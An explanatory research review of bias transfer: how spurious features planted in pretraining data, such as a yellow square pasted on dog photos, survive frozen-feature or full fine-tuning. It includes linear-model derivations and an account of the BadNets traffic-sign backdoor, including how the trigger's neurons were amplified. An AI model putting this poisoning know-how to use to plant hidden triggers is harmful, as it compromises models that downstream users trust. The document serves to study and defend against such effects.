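# Planting spurious features in pretraining data to test whether bias transfers

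## The question and how the experiments are built

Bias transfer is the tendency of a model to keep relying on a misleading feature after someone adapts it to a new task with data in which that feature is not useful. Many image and language models are trained in two rounds, and the people who run the second often cannot control the data used in the first. Since 2022 researchers have studied the problem by deliberately putting a misleading feature into the first dataset and checking whether the finished model still reacts to it.

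In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) ask whether a pretrained model's biases go away when it is trained further on data that doesn't reward them. They start with a case like that of a researcher who wants a model that tells animals apart but has only a small set of labelled photographs. She removes correlations between backgrounds and labels and makes sure that every relevant subgroup has enough pictures. Because the set is too small to train an accurate model on its own, she downloads a model already trained on a huge and perhaps proprietary collection, and continues training it on her photographs. Downloaded models have known biases, such as relying on texture or on where an object sits in the frame, and nothing in her photographs rewards these.

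Her question breaks into narrower ones: how much of her own data it would take, whether it matters how much of the network she lets change, and whether a stronger correlation in the original dataset leaves a stronger bias. The published answers conflict in places, partly because the findings really disagree and partly because researchers use the same words for different things.

### Two rounds of training

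A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights to transform the numbers it receives. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output for each example with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The first round of training, called pretraining or the upstream stage, repeats this over a large dataset. By the end, the earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called the model's internal representation, and the last layer computes weighted sums of those numbers to classify the photograph.

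The second round, called adaptation or the downstream stage, fits the model to a new task. The new task usually has new classes, so the researcher replaces the last layer with one that has random weights. The two main options are then to train only the new layer (frozen-feature transfer) or to let every weight change (full fine-tuning). Salman and colleagues run both with the same training settings. In their frozen-feature runs, they fix the other layers' weights but let the network's normalisation statistics, the averages it uses to rescale its internal signals, adjust to the new data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, train all layers in every experiment, so they describe their results as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can do.

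### Planting a feature and training a control

Most of the experiments follow one plan.

1. The experimenters choose a spurious feature, meaning something in the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. A yellow square in the picture will do, or the gender of the person in a portrait.
2. They plant it upstream, either by pasting it into images of a certain class or by selecting photographs so that feature and label go together.
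3. They train a control model in the same way on upstream data without the planted feature or correlation.
4. They adapt both models to the same downstream task with the same data and settings.
5. At test time they change the feature, leave the rest of the input alone where they can, and compare how far each model's answers move.

The second step borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to random training images and relabels them all as one class. Salman and colleagues keep the original labels and paste their square only onto pictures of dogs. This creates the correlation they want and should leave the dataset's other correlations intact.

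The experiments include a control model because a trigger can cause errors even without a planted association. For example, if a yellow square covers a bird's beak, even a model that was never trained on yellow squares may misclassify the bird. Natural features can have a similar effect. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues pretrained a control model on photographs of cats and dogs without people, and it still reacted slightly when people appeared. They suspect that other objects in the pictures with people were responsible. Strictly, then, bias transfer means that the adapted model relies on the feature more than an otherwise identical model whose upstream data lacked the bias.

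Studies differ in how closely the control matches the model it is compared with. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one model to recognise gender and three controls to recognise hats, bangs and chubby faces, and they use the most biased control as the threshold that the gender model has to exceed. This comparison is looser than the one with the yellow square because the whole pretraining task differs, not just one correlation in the data.

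Experimenters who plant a feature in the upstream data can make a causal claim, because if two models differ only in that data and then behave differently, the planted data caused the difference. Comparing existing models does not support such a claim. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured social bias in 29 existing versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They then built captioning and question-answering systems on top and checked whether the models' ranking by bias before adaptation matched the ranking afterwards. They found no consistent pattern over 28 combinations of metrics and protected attributes. But the 29 models also differ in architecture, training set size and number of examples seen, and any of these could produce a match between the two rankings or hide one. The upstream measurement is also unstable, since the model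 that ranked fourth least gender-biased over the whole image set was the most biased on pictures with guitars.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) falls somewhere in between. It planted no features in pretraining data, but finetuned existing pretrained language models on each other's instruction data and compared their patterns of cognitive bias. The patterns grouped more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data. This suggests that pretraining as a whole shapes the biases, but doesn't identify anything specific in the pretraining data as the cause.

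Planting a feature requires pretraining at least two models. Salman and colleagues needed only about an hour on a single graphics processor for each of their small image networks. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) apply the same plan to language models with 6.9 billion weights in *Alignment Pretraining*, where each run took roughly 20,000 hours of processor time on far faster chips. They add documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, which make up about 1% of the pretraining text, and use an unaltered corpus as the control. All models then get identical post-training, the instruction and preference training that turns a language model into an assistant.

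Cost matters for the evidence because pretraining is partly a matter of chance. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, to let others measure how much such runs differ. Their argument is that a single checkpoint supports claims about that one model and not about the procedure behind it. In a planting experiment the quantity of interest is an average over random starts,

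δ = E[reliance of the planted model] − E[reliance of the control],

and one planted model with one control gives an estimate of δ with an unknown error. Chance differences partly cancel when two variants start from the same checkpoint, but a planted model and its control normally come out of separate pretraining runs. Salman and colleagues and Wang and Russakovsky both report the spread over five random runs. The error bars of Tice and colleagues cover eight wordings of the prompt, and so leave this source of variation out.

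Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, try to reduce the cost by running ten pretraining experiments inside one training run. Together, the experiments change 1.8% of the data. The baseline is an existing model trained in the same way but without the planted changes. Because one experiment could influence another, they devised a test for such interactions and found them negligible in their setup.

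### What "correlation strength" refers to

Papers on bias transfer use "strength" or "correlation" for at least three quantities. Prevalence is the share of upstream examples that carry the planted feature. Reliability is how often examples with the feature have the associated label. The downstream correlation level is how strongly the feature and label are correlated in the adaptation data.

The first two come apart easily. The counts below are invented; each dataset has 1,000 dogs and 9,000 other images.

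| Upstream set | Dogs with square | Dogs without | Others with square | Others without | Prevalence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 0 | 9,000 | 1% | 100% |
| B | 500 | 500 | 0 | 9,000 | 5% | 100% |
| C | 400 | 600 | 100 | 8,900 | 5% | 80% |

The square is five times as common in B as in A, but in both sets it always appears with a dog. In C it is as common as in B but predicts a dog less reliably. The standard correlation coefficient between square and dog depends on both frequency and reliability, and is 0.30 in A, 0.69 in B and 0.54 in C. The correlation is stronger in B than in A because the square is more common, not because it is more reliable.

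Salman and colleagues move along the line from A to B when they vary what they call the strength of the bias. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, where they give a chosen percentage of the images in every class a small cue that matches the label. The cue never points to the wrong class, and they use "perfect correlation" to mean that every image has a cue. Experimenters who plant a correlation by choosing photographs of men and women vary reliability instead, because every face belongs to one of the two annotated groups and prevalence therefore can't change.

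The downstream level describes data from the other stage of training, data that may wear the bias away or feed it. Wang and Russakovsky compute it for an attribute such as bags under the eyes as

N(women, attribute) / [N(women, attribute) + N(men, attribute)],

where N counts images. With equal numbers of men and women in the set, 50% is neutral, and 20% and 80% are equally strong correlations in opposite directions. The fraction also runs the other way round from reliability: it gives the share of women among faces with the attribute, not the share of faces with the attribute among women. A finding that transfer grows with this number is quite compatible with a finding that upstream prevalence makes no difference.

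### What "clean" refers to

"Clean" downstream data can be feature-absent, meaning that the planted feature never appears in them, as in the 2,500 "clean" images that Lubana and colleagues use for adaptation. Such data contain no evidence about the feature, so a model that would follow a planted yellow square and one that would ignore it can fit them equally well.

In balanced data, the feature appears but carries no information about the label. For example, Salman and colleagues add their square at random to images across all the downstream classes and call the result de-biased. A model that still relies on the square makes mistakes during adaptation, so training works against that reliance. For gender, the distinction between balanced and feature-absent data is slightly less clear, because every portrait has the feature. The closest equivalent to feature-absent data is a set of only women,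 where gender never varies.

The third kind is ordinary data that somebody has checked, or at least not tampered with, but that still contain some correlation. Wang and Russakovsky adapt models to data with correlation levels of 20% or 80% before they try milder mixtures. In one test, *BiasFlow* (2026) freezes a network that learned hair colour from portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, then trains a new last layer to recognise smiles on standard, still biased data. Any bias that appears afterwards may come partly from the downstream data, so measuring how much came from upstream requires a comparison with another model that went through the same adaptation.

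To complicate things further, Salman and colleagues also write "clean" for the upstream dataset of their control model.

### Measuring reliance

For triggers the usual measure is the attack success rate, a name left over from research on backdoors, although no attacker need be involved. For a classifier C, an operation T that adds the trigger, an image x and its correct label y,

attack success rate = Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y].

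In words: of the images the model classifies correctly, what share does it get wrong once the trigger is there?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test set has 1,000 images. The planted model gets 800 right, and the square turns 280 of those into errors, a rate of 280/800 = 35%. The control gets 820 right and loses 82, a rate of 10%. Covering part of the picture is evidently enough to cause some errors, and the evidence for bias transfer is the gap of 25 percentage points, not the 35%. (If the two causes of error strike independently, plain subtraction slightly understates the planted one: it would spoil about 28% of the images.)

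This measure has to count errors of any kind, because a downstream task about aircraft or flowers has no "dog" class for the square to point to. The rate therefore does not show whether the errors are concentrated in one class or spread across several. If the square pushes every image towards one flower, the model still classifies pictures of that flower correctly, and they count as unaffected. The measure also ignores images that the model got wrong before the square was added, so two models with different accuracy are tested on somewhat different images.

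When a feature can vary independently of the rest of the picture, experimenters can randomise one and keep the other. Lubana and colleagues test each model on images with the cue, without it, with a cue that no longer matches the label, and with the cue kept but the picture behind it replaced by one from another class. A model that relies on the object should score about equally high in the first three tests and badly in the fourth, where only the cue still matches the label. An earlier paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), reports that its models' ability to rank examples fell to chance when the experimenters scrambled the simplest feature, but stayed perfect when they scrambled everything else.

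Accuracy may be low without the cue, though, either because the model relies on the cue or because it never learned the object properly. A mismatched cue can do more harm than a missing one because it points to a wrong class, so the two scores measure different things. The fourth test also needs downstream classes that the cue still encodes.

Reversing the correlation is a harsher test than scrambling it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high rating, then tests it on reviews in which such mentions go with low ratings. The correlation is in the fine-tuning data rather than the pretraining data, but the same measure works for both. Low accuracy could again mean that the model is simply bad at the task, so the paper compares it with a model trained without the correlation.

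Researchers cannot add gender to a portrait the way they can add a square, so Wang and Russakovsky compare groups of real photographs. Among people without bags under their eyes, they take the share of women whom the model wrongly labels as having them and subtract the same share for men. This difference in false positive rates ignores the cases the model misses, and it depends on the score threshold for a positive prediction. If, hypothetically, a higher threshold cut the two rates from 20% and 10% to 2% and 1%, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to one without any change in the model. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this problem and set each threshold so that the share of predicted positives equals the true share. But the photographs of women and men may also differ in lighting, age or pose, which no threshold can correct. Worst-group accuracy, which *BiasFlow* reports, has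 the same weakness, because a low score can mean either that the model relies on gender or that the images in that group are hard to classify.

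## What linear models predict about the survival of a planted feature

One can derive exactly what adaptation does to a planted feature in a linear classifier. Salman and colleagues open with this case to explain why they expected biases to transfer. The analysis gives precise answers about data size and upstream strength, but it needs some changes before it applies to a network whose last layer the researcher has discarded.

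### The span argument

A linear classifier turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into a score w·x by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Gradient descent trains it by moving the weights w in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are. The logistic loss converts the score into a probability σ(w·x) and compares that with the label y, which is 0 or 1. One step on one image is then

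w ← w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x,

where η is the step size. The expression in brackets is a single number, so every step adds some multiple of the image to the weights. After training on images x₁ to xₙ the weights must have the form

w = w_src + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ,

where w_src stands for the upstream weights. All the sums of multiples of the downstream images make up their span. Now take a direction u that is orthogonal to the span, meaning that u·x = 0 for every downstream image. Then w·u = w_src·u, and the adapted classifier responds to u exactly as the pretrained one did.

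Salman and colleagues name the squared loss in their text but print the gradient of the logistic loss. The argument holds for both, and for any other loss that depends on the image only through the score. With half the squared loss, only the number in brackets changes, becoming w·x − y. Updates with momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one, also stay within the span. Updates with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, do not, but the effect can be tiny. In one of their fine-tuning runs, with 970 images and 25 passes through them, weight decay would have shrunk an otherwise untouched weight by far less than 1%.

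They also write that the classifier keeps its dependence on any bias outside the span of the downstream data. Strictly, training on that data leaves unchanged only the classifier's dependence on the part of the feature that is orthogonal to the span. In raw pixels, a yellow square is not fully orthogonal to ordinary photographs, because they also have something in that corner, and it is sometimes yellow. The exact result applies to an idealised feature that has its own input coordinate.

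### An example with two weights

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, an object coordinate and a square coordinate. The object coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classes are equally common. The square coordinate is 1 if the square is present and 0 if not. Pretraining has left a weight of 1 on the object and 2 on the square, while the control model has weights 1 and 0. Downstream, the label equals the object coordinate, and the square, if it occurs, is independent of the object. Training minimises ½(w·x − y)², averaged over all the images, with a step size of 0.1.

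Before adaptation, an image with object −1 and a square scores −1 + 2 = +1, so it is misclassified. An image with object +1 and a square scores +1 + 2 = +3, so it is still classified correctly. The attack success rate is therefore 50%, compared with 0% for the control.

On feature-absent data the square coordinate is always 0, so the gradient for its weight is also 0 and the weight stays at 2 however long training lasts. The downstream loss is zero from the start, so the problem is not visible in the training curve.

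Let p be the share of images in the balanced data that contain the square. The square is independent of the object, so the average gradient for the object's weight is w_object − 1, which is zero, and the average gradient for the square's weight is p × w_square. Each step therefore multiplies the square's weight by 1 − 0.1p.

| Share of images with the square | Square's weight after 50 steps | Steps until the square no longer changes any answer |
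|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | never |
| 0.05 | about 1.56 | 139 |
| 0.5 | about 0.15 | 14 |

The attack success rate tracks this decline poorly. It stays at 50% until the weight falls below 1, then drops to zero in a single step. An experimenter who measured the rate after 100 steps with p = 0.05 would conclude that the balanced data had no effect, although the weight would already have shrunk by about 40%.

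### More data, and data of the right kind

The example leaves out the number of images. To include it, suppose the n downstream inputs are random and isotropic, favouring no direction in their d-dimensional space. When n is below d, the inputs span a randomly oriented n-dimensional subspace, which contains on average a share n/d of the squared length of any given direction. Training does not change the remaining 1 − n/d. With d = 1,000, training on 100 inputs leaves on average 90% of an upstream direction's squared length unchanged, training on 900 leaves 10%, and training on 1,000 leaves none.

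Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, give the end point of training in closed form. If θ_S are the weights that solve the upstream task and θ_T those that solve the downstream task, fine-tuning under squared loss ends at

P⊥θ_S + P∥θ_T,

where P∥ takes the part of a vector inside the span of the downstream inputs and P⊥ the part orthogonal to it. Their bound on the error for Gaussian inputs contains the same factor, (d − n)/d.

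Isotropic inputs contain a little of every direction, so they eventually reduce the pretrained weights in all of them. But if the square's coordinate is zero in every downstream image, P⊥ preserves the square's full weight even after a million images. The same is true over several successive rounds of adaptation. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) explains that each round projects the current weights onto the set of solutions for the newest task, which leaves the weight on a coordinate unchanged if that coordinate appears in none of the tasks.

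Ordinary test accuracy will not reveal the problem either. The error formula of Shachaf and colleagues weights each direction by how much the downstream inputs vary along it, and that variation is zero for a feature that never occurs in them. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that, for one linear model with plentiful upstream data, learning features upstream always helps the downstream task. A model can benefit in this way and still carry a planted feature.

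Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove the same split for logistic loss, with the downstream data fixing the weights inside their span and the starting point fixing the rest. They infer that pretraining can help only with inputs unlike anything in the downstream set. To check this on real networks, they tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint predicted the label in training but not at test. Pretrained models fine-tuned on these photographs were hardly more robust to the change than models trained from scratch to the same accuracy on data like the training set. When the tint appeared only at test, the pretrained models had a clear advantage. These results fit the linear account, but the pretraining data contained no planted dependence on tint, so the experiment doesn't show that downstream data would have overwritten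 one.

Salman and colleagues' theorem assumes that the logistic loss has a minimum. It has none if a linear classifier can separate the downstream classes perfectly, which is always possible when the n inputs are linearly independent. The inputs usually are independent when n is smaller than d, the case they assume. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so training never reaches a minimum.

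In the example with two weights, training on feature-absent data under logistic loss still leaves the square's weight at 2, but the object's weight climbs from 1 to 2 in a little under 60 steps and reaches 4 after about 550. Once the object's weight is above 2, the square can no longer change an answer. The growth is logarithmic, so if the square had started with a weight of 10, the object would need about 220,000 steps to match it. Upstream strength therefore matters under logistic loss, because it determines whether training lasts long enough for the object's weight to exceed the planted one.

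### A new last layer on frozen features

So far the classifier has kept its old output weights. Frozen-feature transfer discards them with the old last layer, or head, so any bias that still transfers must come through the representation. The span argument can show how this happens. The argument below is a derivation, not a published finding.

A new linear head with weights v gives an image x the score v·h(x), where h(x) is the image's frozen representation. We assume for simplicity that adding the trigger shifts every image's representation by the same vector Δ, which changes the score by v·Δ. If the head's weights start at zero and are trained on clean downstream images, v is a linear combination of those images' representations, so the head can respond only to the part of Δ that lies in their span.

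In a simple example, a model represents each image with two numbers, one that increases with fur and one that increases with yellow squares. The downstream task is to tell furry animals from others. Clean images of furry animals have the representation (+1, 0) and the label +1, while clean images of other animals have (−1, 0) and −1. A linear head trained on these images with squared loss, starting from zero weights, ends with weights (1, 0).

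| Shift caused by the square | Change in score after feature-absent data | Effect of balanced data on the head |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | nothing to remove |
| (2, 0) | 2 | no head removes the bias and still does the task |
| (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | the head (1, −0.75) cancels the shift exactly |

With the shift (0, 2), the network detects the square but passes on no bias, because nothing in the new head's training leads it to use the second number. With (2, 0), the network represents the square the same way it represents fur. A bald animal with a square then has the same representation, (1, 0), as a furry one without it, so a head cannot tell them apart however much balanced data it is trained on. With (1.5, 2), the network represents the square partly as fur, but the square also changes the second number. A head trained on both kinds of animal with squares can use that number to subtract the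 error.

If the head starts from random values, its weight on the second number stays where it began. With a weight of 0.3, for example, the shift (0, 2) changes the score by 0.6. The sign of the weight is random, so the average change in score over many runs is zero. But the attack success rate includes errors in either direction, so these changes can still raise it.

The condition n < d is also harder to meet at a network's last layer than at the pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input numbers, far more than most small datasets have images. But ResNet-18, the network that Salman and colleagues mostly use, passes only 512 numbers to its last layer, and they adapt their ImageNet models to datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. At that layer n is larger than d, so a direction can stay outside the span only if ordinary downstream images never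 produce it.

However, a head may make little use of a direction even if it lies inside the span. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that heads trained on frozen features favour directions along which the representations vary a lot. When large weights are penalised, the penalty for relying on a direction of variance λ is proportional to 1/λ. If squares are rare in the downstream data, the direction that marks them has a small variance, so a penalised head will probably cancel only part of the shift, even where an exact cancellation exists.

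Shachaf and colleagues prove an extreme version of the shift (2, 0). When a deep network made only of linear layers starts from tiny weights and is pretrained on a task with a single output, its early layers collapse onto one direction. If those layers are then frozen, downstream training can only produce a multiple of the upstream solution, c × θ_S, whatever the downstream data contain. With upstream weights of 1 on the object and 2 on the square, the square would always count twice as much as the object. They suggest using larger starting weights or several upstream tasks to avoid this. A network pretrained to distinguish a thousand classes has presumably kept more than one direction.

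### When every layer can change

Full fine-tuning updates the features along with the new head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest such network, where a linear layer B produces the features and a head v produces the score v·Bx. The gradient for B again contains the input as a factor, so the features Bu never change if u is orthogonal to all downstream inputs. The head does change, and so do the features of everything inside the span of those inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove that it lowers accuracy on unfamiliar inputs when the pretrained features are good, because the head is fitted to altered features and then applied to unaltered ones.

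The same mismatch should weaken the bias from a planted feature under full fine-tuning. This too is a derivation, in Kumar and colleagues' setting. Suppose the representation is a single number, which the object moves by 1 and the square by 2, and the new head starts at zero. If the features are frozen, the head grows to 1 and the square changes the score by 2. If both layers train on feature-absent data, the head and the object's feature weight grow together, with the difference of their squares constant, until their product is 1. The head is then about 0.79 and the object's feature weight about 1.27. The square's feature weight is still 2, but the head now multiplies it by about 0.79, so the square changes the score by only about 1.57.

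Kumar and colleagues recommend training the head alone first and then all the layers. In the example, the head reaches 1 in the first stage, which leaves no error for the second stage to correct, so the square keeps its full effect of 2. Over ten tests on unfamiliar images, the two-stage method averaged 68.9% accuracy, against 66.2% for training the head alone and 59.3% for full fine-tuning. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) supports the explanation with a different analysis, in which the features change less if the head already predicts well and has grown large. The method works because it preserves the pretrained features, which will include a planted one.

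The linear theory predicts that fine-tuning does not move the representations of inputs orthogonal to the training data. Kumar and colleagues measured this movement for animal photographs in a ResNet-50. Images like the training set moved by 0.0188 on average and unfamiliar ones by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign, but the unfamiliar images still moved almost 90% as far. Some movement is consistent with the theory, because brown bears are not orthogonal to black bears. But a deep network also processes all images with the same weights, so a change made for one image will usually affect others.

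*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to extend the span argument to such networks. It argues that fine-tuning with a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights behaves like training a linear model whose inputs are the sensitivities of the network's output to each of its weights, rather than pixels or words. The updates then stay in the span of the downstream examples' sensitivities. Fine-tuning leaves a trigger's effect unchanged only to the extent that adding the trigger alters the sensitivities in directions that no downstream example shares. Because the trigger and the downstream examples share weights, this is likely to be at most partly true. We should therefore expect fine-tuning on data without the feature to erode the trigger's effect, even though the simple model predicts no erosion. The speed of erosion may depend on settings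 such as the learning rate, which matter in experiments with deep networks.

### Does a larger upstream weight survive better?

In the one-layer model the answer is trivially yes: whatever lies outside the span survives at its full upstream size. With more layers the theory becomes less simple. Shachaf and colleagues find that in a linear network of unlimited depth, fine-tuning rescales the surviving part by

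‖P∥θ_T‖ / ‖P∥θ_S‖,

the size of the downstream solution inside the span divided by the size of the upstream one there. Suppose the upstream weights are 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 2. One layer would keep the 4, while the very deep network halves it to 2. But if only the square's weight is larger, so that the upstream weights are 1 and 4, the ratio is 1 and the 4 survives. Depth cancels the overall scale of the upstream solution and leaves the square's weight relative to the object's.

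These results assume that the old output weights stay in place. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) instead resets the last layer, as researchers do in practice. It analyses diagonal linear networks, in which every input coordinate has its own path to the output. Among the solutions that fit the downstream data, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty for using a coordinate can depend on its upstream weight. For a coordinate that never appears downstream, the value with the smallest penalty is zero. A planted feature on its own path therefore disappears once the last layer is reset, as it does for the shift (0, 2).

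A feature's upstream weight can matter if the feature appears downstream and could help explain the labels. In the regime where fine-tuning reuses old features with little change, the penalty on a downstream weight β is β² divided by the size of the upstream weight. Suppose the object and the square always agree in the downstream data, so any split of the downstream weight between them fits the labels equally well. If the object's upstream weight is 1 and the square's is 2, the split with the smallest penalty gives the square two thirds. If the square's upstream weight is 8 instead, it gets eight ninths. In other regimes, the penalty does not depend on the upstream weight. The regime depends on how large the initial weights were before pretraining, how they were distributed between the layers, and the size of the reset head. Anguita and colleagues confirmed in a ResNet that such scales affect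 accuracy after fine-tuning, but they did not control which features the two tasks shared, so the prediction remains theoretical for spurious features.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the pretrained output and reach yet another conclusion. In the limit they study, where the two layers start almost evenly matched, a coordinate with a nonzero upstream weight of any size incurs no penalty downstream as long as it keeps its sign. They prove that fine-tuning, if stopped in time, finds all the relevant features and adds no irrelevant ones, but it may retain irrelevant ones that it inherited, which would include a planted feature. Their inputs are Gaussian, though, so every feature appears downstream and training can refit its weight. A feature that never appears downstream keeps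 its upstream weight because fine-tuning has no data to refit it.

### Predictions that an experiment can test

When the downstream data lacks the planted feature, the number of images should make little difference once there are enough to teach the task. The number of training steps may matter more, because under logistic loss the weights on the other features keep growing. Experimenters usually train for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a larger dataset also gets more steps, and a test of dataset size has to hold the number of steps constant.

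On balanced data, the linear model predicts that how much the bias falls per pass depends on the number of images with the square. For example, a set of 100 images and a set of 1,000 images, each with 50 squares, contain the same number of counterexamples. The bias should fall about ten times faster per step in the smaller set, where half the images have the square. But with batches of equal size, a pass through the larger set takes ten times as many steps, so the bias should fall by about the same amount per pass in both.

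Freezing the pretrained features should preserve more of the bias than full fine-tuning, and training the head first should preserve about as much as freezing. Balanced data should remove the bias under full fine-tuning, given enough steps. With frozen features, the outcome depends on whether the representation separates the square from the features the task needs. An experimenter can check this in advance by training a linear classifier to detect the square from the frozen representation. If the classifier works equally well on all the downstream classes, a new head has the information to cancel the bias. Balanced data will not help if the classifier cannot distinguish the square from a dog.

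Experimenters set the planted feature's prevalence or reliability, so its upstream weight has to be derived from these. If the square is the only feature the upstream model can use, and labels are +1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, its weight under squared loss converges to 2r − 1, where r is the reliability. Prevalence affects only how fast it converges. For the invented upstream sets A (1% prevalence, full reliability), B (5%, full) and C (5%, 80%), the weights after 500 steps of size 0.1 are about 0.39, 0.92 and 0.55. After 10,000 steps they are 1, 1 and 0.6. Higher prevalence therefore gives a larger weight in a short pretraining run, but in a long run only reliability makes a difference. Real models have other features that compete with the square, so the numbers will differ.

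*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theory of backdoor attacks on linear classifiers, finds that the classifier's alignment with the trigger direction peaks at some trigger strength, so making the trigger more conspicuous does not always make the classifier depend on it more.

A real effect of upstream strength may not show up in the attack success rate. In the example with two weights, squares with upstream weights of 5 and 2 cause the same number of errors on feature-absent data, since both are enough to change the answer. On balanced data with p = 0.5, the stronger bias takes 32 steps to become harmless and the weaker one takes 14, but measuring only at the end of a long run would miss this difference too. The change in the score when the square is added would show the difference in both cases.

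## A yellow square planted in ImageNet

The yellow square used to study bias comes from computer security research. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked whether a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier survives when someone downloads the classifier and retrains it for another country's signs.

Gu and colleagues started with a dataset of 8,612 images of U.S. signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted a small picture, such as a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of some signs and gave these copies wrong labels. The early layers of their network were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image to pick up edges, colours and shapes. Three fully connected layers then turned the result into a class. To adapt the network to Swedish signs, which come in five classes, they kept the convolutional layers and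 retrained the other three from scratch on signs without squares.

The adapted network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% when the signs carried the trigger, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. A control that started from a U.S. network trained without the trigger dropped 2.5 points, from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the control on ordinary signs, so a user who tested it only on those would have had no reason to suspect it.

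These averages combine classes with very different results. On warning signs, the control lost 17.3 points when the trigger was present, almost as much as the 22.6 the planted network lost. On mandatory signs, the control lost 4.8 points and the planted network lost 22.3. Without a control, the backdoor would have seemed to do about equal damage in both classes.

Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by a factor k before the retraining to make the neurons respond more strongly.

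| k | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Drop in points | Drop as a share of accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 | 18% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 | 30% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 | 34% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 | 45% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 | 48% |

The last column gives the lowest attack success rate that is consistent with the accuracies. The average drop of 25% in the paper's abstract is for the version with k = 20, not the plain backdoor.

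Retraining cannot adjust weights that receive no signal, as with a new linear head that starts from random weights. Ordinary Swedish signs do not activate the three groups of neurons, so the new layers' weights on those neurons keep their random starting values. When the trigger appears, these weights pass on a signal that the Swedish training never shaped. A larger k makes that signal more disruptive. On this account, the errors come from noise, and the adapted network does not associate the trigger with any particular kind of sign. This account is a derivation that accuracy figures alone cannot confirm.

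*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020), a survey of such attacks, says that a basic backdoor can still do harm if the user retrains only the last layer. It considers the backdoor "virtually eliminated" if the user fine-tunes the whole network, citing work from 2017 and 2018. By this account, only people who freeze most of their network would need to worry about the yellow square. Aleksander Mądry co-authored both the survey and the paper that qualified its claim two years later.

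### Squares on dogs

Salman and colleagues worked with ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, 118 of which are kinds of dog. They pasted a yellow square onto a share of the dog pictures, left the labels as they were, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 16 passes through the data. As a control, they trained another ResNet-18 on the unaltered collection. They then adapted both networks to other image datasets that contained no squares, and measured the attack success rate by adding the square to the test images.

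If the classes are about equally large, putting a square on 10% of the dog pictures changes only roughly 1.2% of all the pictures. Putting one on every dog picture would change 11.8%.

The planted correlation was also weaker than in a typical backdoor attack. As Goldblum and colleagues explain, an attacker who gives pictures a wrong label forces the network to rely on the trigger, because nothing else in those pictures matches the label. In Salman and colleagues' data, the dog itself matches the label. A network that already recognises every dog learns nothing from the square, which can help only with dogs that are hard to make out. The square also doesn't reveal the breed. If the squares are spread evenly over the breeds, a picture with a square is certain to show a dog but has less than a 1% chance of showing any given breed. The network picks up the square anyway, which makes the experiment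 more relevant to accidental biases, since these also tend to be correct but redundant.

### Frozen features and full fine-tuning

With frozen features, the bias transferred consistently across the downstream datasets. The attack success rate was higher for the network pretrained on data with squares than for the control. Salman and colleagues give these rates in charts rather than in the text, so the direction of the results is clearer than their size. The error bars show one standard deviation over five random trials.

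Salman and colleagues present this as the same kind of transfer that Gu and colleagues studied, but they trained only a single linear layer, whereas Gu and colleagues retrained three layers from scratch. A linear layer can only compute weighted sums of the features it receives, so how the square changes its output depends more directly on what the pretrained network computes.

The bias still transferred when every layer was fine-tuned, but less strongly. This held across the downstream datasets, and it contradicts the survey's claim if that claim is taken as a general rule. The weaker transfer agrees with the prediction from linear models that freezing preserves more of a planted feature.

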